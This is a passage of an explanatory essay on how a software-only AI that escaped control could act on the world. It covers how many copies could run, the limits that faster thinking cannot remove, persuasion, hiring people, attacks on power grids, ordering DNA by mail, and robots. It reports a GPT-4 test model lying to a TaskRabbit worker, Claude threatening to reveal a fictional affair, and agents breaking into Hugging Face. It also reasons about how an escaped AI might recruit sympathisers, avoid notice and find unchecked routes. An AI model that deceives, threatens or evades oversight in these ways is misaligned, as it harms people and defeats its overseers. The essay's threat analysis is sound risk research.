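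An AI that doesn't need sleep can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee, who works about 40. Hospitals and power stations also get round-the-clock coverage, by employing people in shifts.

### Learning and death

A human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to raise and educate. Sotala cites estimates that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Each new worker has to start from nothing. Developers spend far more to train a leading model, but they pay only once, and each new copy starts with everything the model has learned.

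In a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton explained why knowledge cannot be copied directly from one brain to another. He called a computation "mortal" if what it has learned cannot be separated from the hardware it runs on. The connection strengths in a person's brain suit that brain's neurons and would be useless in anyone else's. When a person dies, their knowledge is lost, except for what they passed on. Passing it on is slow, because a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits.

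Engineers make digital chips behave identically, so the same weights work on any suitable machine. Copies can also learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, which can mean exchanging billions of numbers. Making chips behave identically takes energy. Hinton thought mortal hardware could use far less power, because it would not have to behave exactly like every other machine. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.

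Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising every hour, so that each would know what the others had just learned. Developers do something like this during training, but the weights of a working model normally stay fixed afterwards, and an instance loses what it has learned when the session ends unless it writes it down. The agents at Hugging Face shared their discoveries by posting messages, as people would, but this was still quick because they didn't need to train newcomers. Trammell notes that new instances can start with the same weights and background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education.

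Sotala also suggested that digital minds might share separate skills as modules. Copies of the same model can do this to some extent by sharing a small set of changes to their weights. Nobody can yet routinely transfer a skill from one model to another with a different design, and Bostrom expected direct memory transfer to need a standard format.

Death is much less final for an AI than for a human, because a model can be copied and so can outlast every machine it has run on. But stored copies, however many there are, can do no harm until a person or a program loads one onto working chips.

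### How many copies could run?

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known estimate in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. It takes far more computation to train a model than to run one copy of it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

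Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought that so many copies could threaten civilisation even if none was cleverer than a capable person. They could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

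No known training run has come close to 10³⁰ operations. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. By Karnofsky's method, that much computation would run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

However, the amount of computation each copy needs is very uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* got about 100,000 workers by dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the human brain, but its own estimate, based on how many tokens the chips could produce, was about 500 times higher. If the token-based estimate is right about how little computation a copy needs, the computing power used to train Grok 4 could run about 8 million copies. But current systems cannot do everything a human worker can, so a token-based count does not measure how many people they could fully replace.

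More recent estimates start from the supply of chips. The supply of fast memory limits how many AI processors can be made, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the memory expected to ship from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many agents the resulting processors could run. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions with today's most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running at once.

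| Estimate | Computing counted | Copies or agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Training of a future human-level AI | About 300 million for a year |
| Same method, Grok 4 | Largest training run listed | About 160,000 for a year |
| 01.me, early 2026 | The world's AI computing | 6.8 million working a 40-hour week |
| Li and Bye, leading models | Hardware from 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million at once |
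| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | Hardware from 2025 to 2027 | About 1.9 billion at once |

The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *Counting AGIs* collects earlier forecasts, including one by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that developers might run 100 million human-equivalents once they had AGI.

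An escaped model would have only a small share of this capacity, since companies bought the chips for their own models and customers. With 1 per cent of the world's 2025 to 2027 AI hardware, it could run between about 330,000 and 1.7 million instances, but somebody would probably notice the loss. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, finds his conclusion plausible and argues that the conclusion does not depend on such large numbers. This seems right for sabotage, because a few hundred skilled intruders could do great damage, but running an economy without people would take far more.

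Price is a weaker limit than the supply of chips. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 an hour, which would cost $9 at Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. The 84 working years in the earlier example would cost about $1.5 million, plus the cost of the tokens the agents read. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If that continues, a year later the same work would cost less than $120,000.

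### What faster thinking cannot hurry

Suppose a company takes 50 weeks to design a new part for a machine. Its engineers spend 40 weeks thinking and 10 weeks waiting for a workshop to make and test the part. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in less than seven hours, but would still wait 10 weeks for the workshop. The whole project would be only about five times faster.

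Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that goes faster, and *n* is how many times faster it goes. In the example, *f* is 0.8 and *n* is 1,000, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.0008), or 4.98. Even infinitely fast thinking would not raise the speed-up above 5. Amdahl devised the rule for work divided among many processors, so it also applies to work divided among many instances.

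| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |

As Sotala explains, the computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. The AI in the example might compare a million designs before sending one to the workshop, so the part would be better but arrive no sooner. It could also start other projects while it waited. Amdahl's law limits the speed of each project, but not how many can run at once if there are enough workshops.

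Trammell sees a similar limit in research itself. He writes that adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory would not double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of making a change, testing it and learning from the result. Better simulations would let them run more tests at once, but those simulations have to be developed first. He still thinks automating research would probably cause an explosion in technology, though perhaps a slower one than the usual models predict.

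Economists have a comparable formula for work that needs both researchers and computing power. With one plausible setting of this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress in AI software by at most about 30 times, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. At that speed, a decade of progress would still take only four months.

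Amdahl's law is more reassuring about projects that need a lot of building, such as a new chip factory, than about breaking into computers or stealing money, where an AI may have almost nothing physical to wait for.

### What takes the place of a body

An AI has no human body, but it needs chips, electricity, cooling and network links to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the power capacity of OpenAI's computing at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes, or 95 million human brains at 20 watts each. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion.

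Buildings like these are much easier to find than a fugitive, and they are concentrated in a few countries. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If cooling fails, the chips must shut down or overheat, and if the network fails, the instances inside can no longer reach anything outside. People also have to maintain the sites. However, a single instance needs only a tiny part of such a site, so it is much harder to find than the building.

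An AI also depends on sensors. A person in a locked room can look around, but an instance of an AI receives only text, images and measurements from the sources someone has connected to it, and people could falsify these inputs. However, an instance with access to thousands of cameras could watch far more places than any person could.

Copies also share faults. Suppose three people check a plan, each of them misses a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will miss the error only 2.8 per cent of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot will still miss it 10 per cent of the time. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of present systems. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers eventually to make teams of AIs more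 varied than human teams. Shared faults also help defenders, because a trick that fools one copy will often fool the rest.

### Organisations already escape some of these limits

A large company works in many places at once, employs people in shifts and outlives all of them. Sotala describes the argument that corporations, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would make such agents stronger without changing what they are. He answers that adding employees lets an organisation do more things at once but does not make any employee think faster. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups within them can take control for their own ends.

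Copies that shared a single goal could avoid these conflicts. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan". But copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because each instance also responds to its own instructions and to what has happened in its session. At Hugging Face, some agents refused to take part in an attack that others had joined, though more than one model was involved. Copying alone may therefore not be enough for perfect cooperation, which a designer or an AI would have to bring about.

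People have had trouble controlling organisations, even with laws, courts and the power to arrest their directors. An AI that worked like an organisation but had no directors to arrest would be a serious problem even if it thought no faster than people.

### Does skill in the world need a body?

Supporters of embodied cognition argue that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early case against AI on these grounds in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people get around mostly by skill rather than by following rules, and that their bodies and needs give them a sense of what matters in a situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that a robot should keep checking the world instead of relying on a detailed internal description, because the world is "its own best model".

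An experiment with kittens supports part of this view. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the carousel round, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Outside the carousel, the kittens that had walked could use their eyes to guide their movements, for example to avoid a drop. The kittens that had ridden could not do this until they had spent some time moving about freely, so they had not learned it from seeing alone.

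Robots have had similar trouble. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play a board game like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. By this view, a model trained on text may know a great deal about plumbing and be unable to mend a pipe. It would have to learn by trying, and thinking faster would not shorten the wait to see whether a repair leaks.

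However, language models have shown that some abilities depend less on having a body than Dreyfus supposed. He thought digital computers would be unable to translate everyday language, but models without bodies now do it well. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that these models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they still rely on human experience. That may be true, but learning from other people's experience could be enough for an AI to deceive someone or break into a network.

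Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed, which shows that a person can keep using knowledge with very little movement. But he had learned to see, speak and handle objects as a healthy child, so his case does not show that a mind could gain the same understanding without ever having had a body.

Copying weakens the embodied view more than either of these examples does. Each kitten had to walk for itself because nobody can copy what one kitten has learned into another. If one robot learns to walk on ice, its developers can copy what it learned to every robot of the same design. Robots with other designs or worn joints might need more practice. A body may still be necessary for learning a skill, but not every copy would have to learn it for itself.

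Karnofsky explains how AIs could be dangerous without bodies by comparing them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet. If those people were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, he writes, people on Earth should be worried. The comparison assumes skills like ours, which supporters of embodied cognition would not grant to an AI. But they would have a hard time arguing that every dangerous skill depends on having a body, since agents without bodies have already broken into computer systems.

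### Which limits remain

The table sorts the human limits by what happens to them in software.

| Human limit | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Years of learning for each new worker | Vanishes once one copy has learned |
| Fatigue | Mostly vanishes, though long tasks still go wrong more often |
| One place at a time | Moves to wherever there are suitable chips |
| One pair of hands | Vanishes for digital work and remains for physical work |
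| Slow nerves | Shrink, and the delay moves to networks, other software and physical processes |
| Death | Moves from the single body to the last usable copy and the chips to run it |

AIs can already be copied, and this is their biggest difference from a human opponent. Their speed advantage is still modest, and in most physical projects it would soon run into delays that faster thinking can't remove. An escaped AI would be most dangerous at entirely digital work that is easy to divide among many copies, such as attacking thousands of computer systems at once or deceiving thousands of people. It would have much less of an advantage at building things, because it would need people or their machines to do the work and would have to wait for them.

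## How could software act on the world without a robot?

Software that can send messages, log in to other computers and spend money can already affect the physical world. It can get people to act for it, send commands to networked machinery, or order goods from laboratories and factories. Office workers do all of this from their desks every day. It is harder to say how far an AI would get by the same means if people did not want it to succeed.

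### The worker who asked if it was a robot

The best-known case is from 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR) tested GPT-4 before its release. Newspapers reported that the model had tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. But according to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers had told the model in its prompt to hire somebody to get past the puzzle. They had also given it an account on TaskRabbit (a site for odd jobs), a false name, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it.

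The model offered $20, and a worker set up the account it wanted. Then another puzzle blocked the login. The model planned to pass the puzzle to another instance of itself, but the researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker did. When yet another puzzle appeared, the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker sent the answer and received five stars and a 10 per cent tip, but the puzzle had expired by then.

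The researchers came up with the idea of hiring the worker, but the model came up with the lie. The worker had guessed the truth but accepted an excuse that most polite people would hesitate to question.

### Agents as employers

By 2026 an agent could hire people without a researcher's help. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened that February, lets software search for workers, post jobs and arrange payment. In December it advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people gains every physical ability a person has, such as driving a car or dealing with others face to face.

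The market is smaller than its publicity suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The site's homepage claimed 12,049 "total bounties", but that was the total number of places for workers in those listings, since a single listing can offer the same small job to hundreds of people. Workers had filled about 295 of the places, although the listings had drawn more than 50,000 applications. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed nobody hired. One of the researchers applied to follow an Instagram page, did so and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid.

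It is also unclear how many of the employers are machines. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, but people can use those too. A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined 779 jobs from a snapshot taken on 31 May. Nearly half required some physical action, and requesters had already cancelled more than half. Only 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, under 20 displayed names. Two rival markets together listed one job.

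An agent that hires a stranger has to check whether the stranger did the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent of listings included a request for a photograph and 31 per cent included a request for proof of identity. Photographs can be faked, so an AI employer is an easy target for fraud.

The worker knows even less about the employer. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 listings Mehta and Deshkumar studied as coming from a human, including every one that came through a software channel. Workers see their own task but not its purpose, so a person could contribute to something harmful by doing a job that looks dull. Some listings were plainly suspicious, such as requests to create fraudulent accounts or impersonate somebody. The median pay across the site was $25. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but the site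 had no such screening. So far, though, the clearest abuse they found seems to be the work of human criminals using the site's automation.

An AI agent can also employ people for longer periods. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop did not need, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs. Luna shows that an agent can recruit and direct people when a company signs the lease and guarantees the wages. An escaped AI would have to find someone to provide that backing, or rely on workers who don't require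 it.

### Persuasion, deception and threats

Hinton's prediction that an AI would talk people into pulling the levers depends on how well it persuades, and there is now good evidence on this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included champion debaters who had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and stood to win up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

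Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were about as likely to be moved by false claims as by true ones.

The effects faded. After five to ten months, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment there was no detectable effect on a new donation. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about an AI that needs only one favour, such as the delivery of a parcel, because a person who later has second thoughts cannot undo the delivery.

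Getting people to act is different from changing their minds. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to seek out sympathisers, such as people who already think machines should be free, than to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, whereas most strangers would close the window.

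Deception over a longer period has been studied less. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. About ten of them (46 per cent) complied with a request from the AI, and about four (18 per cent) with a request from the human. The sample is tiny, but the result fits what 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia told the researchers. There, 87 per cent of the staff did scripted conversation of the kind a language model can take over, and the gangs were already using such models.

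The compounds' bosses control workers with guards, debts and beatings. An AI has none of these and could threaten only what it can reach, such as a person's secrets, files or money. Claude did this when it threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair. Someone under threat also has a strong reason to go to the police.

A large number of approaches raises the chance that somebody will report one. Suppose one person in a hundred does:

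1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

After a hundred approaches, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person has told somebody, and after five hundred the chance is over 99 per cent. But a report helps only if someone acts on it. Romance scammers contact huge numbers of people and their victims complain, yet by Gressel and colleagues' figures fewer than one perpetrator in 2,000 is caught. An AI that behaved like an ordinary swindler could go unnoticed among the human ones for a long time.

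### How a command reaches a valve

Suppose a sensor in a water company's tank measures the water level and sends it to a controller, a small industrial computer that does one job. When the level drops, the controller signals a motor to open a valve. An engineer in a control room watches the level on a screen and can tell the controller to open the valve early. A circuit breaker in an electricity substation, which is a large switch, works in much the same way. A command to open it cuts off the line.

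A valve or breaker carries out a command regardless of who sent it. Software that takes over an engineer's computer or the controller can therefore move real machinery without a body. The harm depends partly on physical features that no command can alter, such as an overflow pipe that keeps a tank from bursting however long the valve stays open. Many plants also keep their control networks apart from the internet and install separate safety devices that shut equipment down when a reading goes out of range.

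Governments have shown that attackers can get past such defences. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran by making them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant may have lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

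Few groups could have repeated this attack. The plant had no internet connection, so the program had to get in on equipment that people carried. The program's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, knew the plant's machinery in detail and reportedly tested the attack on copies of the centrifuges first. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

In December 2015 attackers opened breakers at three electricity companies in western Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Lee, Assante and Conway, who analysed the attack for the SANS Institute and the North American power industry, concluded that the attackers had been in the companies' networks for six months or more. The attackers used the time to learn how each company ran its grid. Operators watched the attackers move the cursors on their screens. The companies sent crews to the substations to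 close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, but repairing the control systems took far longer.

A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the malicious program itself sent the commands to the breakers, so the attackers did not have to control each step by hand. Later analysis by the security company Dragos suggested that they had also meant to disable protective equipment, which could have caused lasting damage when engineers restored the power. That attempt failed because of mistakes in the program. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

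The Ukrainian cases show that code can black out a city, but even a state with trained people and months to prepare kept the power off for only an hour or an afternoon. The outages were short partly because Ukraine still had crews who could work the breakers by hand. A more automated grid with fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover.

### What AI adds to an attack

Much of the preparation for these attacks consisted of reading, searching and trying things on computers, which large numbers of AI agents can do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have become better at finding software vulnerabilities and that AI companies increasingly see attackers, some linked to states, using their models. The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws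 recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled.

None of this measures the ability to damage machinery. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reached servers and data, not industrial equipment such as turbines. Bengio and colleagues explain that test scores can be too high because a model saw the answers in training, or too low because the testers failed to bring out what it can do. Outsiders have sometimes got more from a model than its developer's tests did. It is also hard to tell from the traces of a real attack how much an AI contributed.

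An AI would still need to know how the particular plant is set up. Two water companies may use the same controller but connect it to quite different pipes, and the drawings may exist only on paper. An intruder can learn some of this by watching the system, as the attackers in Ukraine did, but that takes time. A wrong guess may trip a safety device and bring an engineer to look. Stuxnet's makers avoided guessing by practising on real machines, and an AI would need to get hold of such machines to do the same.

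Security people worry more about many simultaneous intrusions than about any single one. The Ukrainian companies could send a crew to each affected substation, but no company keeps enough crews for all its substations at once. Many instances of an AI could prepare intrusions in parallel and wait to use them together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how a power cut can weaken communications, which slows repairs and prolongs the power cut. They caution that models of linked networks do not show that a real grid would fail in this way, because backup supplies and emergency procedures can interrupt this cycle.

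Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws first, but they adopt them more slowly, partly because there is no agreed way to assure the quality of AI security tools. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times in ten, but a power company cannot install one that might cut the power. Industrial equipment also stays in service for decades, and its owners may have to stop production to update it.

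### Yudkowsky's mail-order argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, described the most ambitious version of the third route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He imagined a superintelligence that has only an internet connection and works out how to design proteins that do what it wants. It orders the matching DNA from companies that make it to specification, then pays, deceives or blackmails someone to receive and combine the deliveries. The resulting proteins build tiny machines, which build better ones, until the AI has tools that no longer depend on people.

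Yudkowsky wanted to show that confinement to a computer gives weak protection against a mind that can invent new technology. The only outside help his example requires is some companies doing their normal business and one helper who does not understand the job, but the AI must be very capable. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in the early 2000s that machines that place molecules one by one could not work as their advocates described. The engineer Eric Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. Nobody has built the general-purpose kind that Yudkowsky's story relies on.

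Other parts of the story look less fanciful than they did in 2008. AI systems can now predict the shapes of many proteins and design new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a model to design the complete genome of a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment and automate the cycle of designing, testing and redesigning proteins. Customers already order experiments from automated laboratories over the internet and send factories drawings for custom parts the same way. People in these laboratories and factories still load the supplies, repair the machines and inspect the output.

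The helper would probably be a beginner, so it matters how much an AI can teach one. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. However, answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through practical work. A study by Anthropic found that models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. All these studies were small. Some experts think that equipment, controlled materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices.

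### Who checks the order

Companies that make DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask customers who they are and what the order is for. This screening is an obvious place to stop a mail-order attack by a terrorist or an AI. But it does not cover every supplier, and it works best against dangers that are already listed. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would order something nobody had seen before. The design software adds little protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

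A supplier may also refuse an order because the payment fails, the address looks odd, or the company sells only to institutions it knows. An AI could try another supplier or use a front company, but each attempt would leave another record.

### Experiments that fail

Another objection to Yudkowsky is that inventing things takes experiments, and most experiments fail. AI-designed proteins often do not work when somebody makes them. A superintelligence would no doubt choose better designs, but it would probably still have to test them.

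Suppose each new design has a 10 per cent chance of working, and the laboratory needs two weeks to make and test it. An AI that orders one design at a time will wait 20 weeks on average for a success. If it orders 50 different designs at once, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

so it will almost certainly succeed in the first two weeks. But if the project has ten stages and each builds on the result of the last, it will still take about 20 weeks, and the AI will have placed 500 orders. Trying many things in parallel saves time at the price of more money and more attention. The arithmetic also assumes that the designs fail independently, which is doubtful if they all come from copies of one model with the same blind spots.

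A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that 20 weeks is not long, and that perhaps nobody would be watching. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the need for experiments makes the scenario impossible. But the objection still considerably weakens the version in which an AI goes from an internet connection to a new technology in days, before people can react.

An AI therefore does not need a body to have physical effects. Workers have already run errands for agents, and code has already opened circuit breakers. But every route relies on people or systems that can refuse, fail or detect something odd. The AI would have its best chance where these checks are missing, such as a site that does not screen its jobs, a controller nobody watches or a supplier that ships to anyone. It could bypass some of those people by taking over robots, vehicles and other machines that can move.

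## What could an AI do with robots, vehicles and drones?

If an AI took over moving machines today, cars and large drones would be more dangerous than humanoid robots. They can already do serious damage, while the best humanoid robots still fail at many household chores.

### From camera to motor

Most robots repeat movements that somebody programmed, or follow a person at a remote control. Newer ones run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Google DeepMind released one in July 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how it works with a second model that makes the plans. *CLIFT* (2026) describes the lower levels of a similar system on the Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid. Together they give this chain from a request to a movement:

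1. Someone asks the robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The planning model looks at the camera images and breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the table.
2. The vision-language-action model turns the images and the current step into target angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking speed and direction.
3. A controller, which learned by trial and error, turns those targets into commands for every joint.
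4. The motors move. The planning model checks the result and has the robot try again if the step failed.

The model that controls the G1 robot sets 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and gets a new camera image only after the robot has finished that movement. If a bottle starts to slip just after the model gets an image, the bottle could hit the floor before the next image arrives.

The planning is done in words, so a general language model can do it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that such models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. An escaped AI that gained access to a robot might therefore supply only the plan and use the robot's own software to carry out the movements.

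Google also has a smaller model that runs on the robot's own computer, so the robot would keep working if someone cut its internet connection. The model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model trained once for many different robots. It beat most of the models that other teams had trained for one benchmark each. Both models make it easier for an AI to move from one kind of machine to another.

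### How often the robots succeed

Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand, and can work for several minutes on a job that requires hundreds of decisions. Parada gives no success rates and says the robots still need to improve in speed and precision. Google has since released a faster robot model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites.

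Other laboratories have published figures. *LM-X* (2026) reports tests of three models on seven tasks with four kinds of real robot, after each model had received the same practice examples. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) covers four tasks on real robots, including one in which two robots unscrew a cap together. Both that paper and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) include results from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. The Xiaomi model learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings.

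| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, real robots | *LM-X* | 73.5% |
| The same seven tasks | Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 | 50.7% |
| The same seven tasks | Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 36.4% |
| Four tasks, real robots | *World Dreamer v5-lite* | 78.8% |
| The same four tasks | Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 65.0% |
| Simulated household | *World Dreamer v5-lite* | 58.1% |
| Simulated household | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 57.4% |

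The same model, π0.5, succeeded 65 per cent of the time in one laboratory and 36 per cent in another. A score therefore depends heavily on the tasks, the robots and the practice a model gets. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a paper from November, makes this point in its title. Both laboratories also compared their models with π0.5 after Physical Intelligence had presented its successor in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) that April. The samples are small too, with 20 trials for each task in the seven-task test. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.

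The simulated household shows more clearly what still fails. World Dreamer's model succeeded in 80.8 per cent of simple tasks it had trained on, 60.0 per cent of familiar combinations and only 30.6 per cent of new combinations. Some of this drop is what anyone would expect when errors add up. If a robot gets each action right 80.8 per cent of the time and cannot retry, its chance of completing five in a row is

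0.808⁵ = 0.34

But the model does much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, which suggests that it also has trouble applying its training to new tasks.

A family would soon return a robot that dropped one plate in five. An attacker could put up with more failures, but a robot can't try again as easily as a program can. If it falls over or its battery runs out, it may stay there until somebody comes.

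### Does a robot need good hands?

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to warehouse machines, thinks humanoid robots are much further from human skill than their makers suppose. He wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record them, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

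A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Tesla and the robot company Figure planned to train their humanoids on videos of people at work, which capture how hands move but not what they feel. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took four times as long.

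A robotics researcher who commented on the essay drew a different lesson from the same experiment. The woman had relied on touch all her life but found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. His own laboratory's soft robot hands can handle objects with no sensors at all, because their material gives way on contact. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) supports adding touch for complicated tasks with a lot of contact but notes that nobody has shown that every task needs it.

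Binder answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that poor hands can do a lot under good control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Binder concludes that once AI can do all the cognitive work people do, simple grippers will be enough for a great deal of physical work, especially in factories that no longer have to suit human workers.

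His examples show that a machine can be useful without a humanlike hand, but in every case it was controlled by a person who had spent years learning how objects behave. Someone using a split hook can also feel its cable pull. Binder assumes an AI with similar competence, which present robots lack. Robots have tied knots and sealed bags, which counts against the strongest version of Brooks's view, although he had already warned that a hand that does one task in a video may fail at the next.

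They also disagree about timing. Brooks thought in 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called the problem "a few-years-away problem" that March, according to Scientific American. Brooks's company sells wheeled robots and Huang's sells chips to robot makers, so each has a commercial reason to hold his view.

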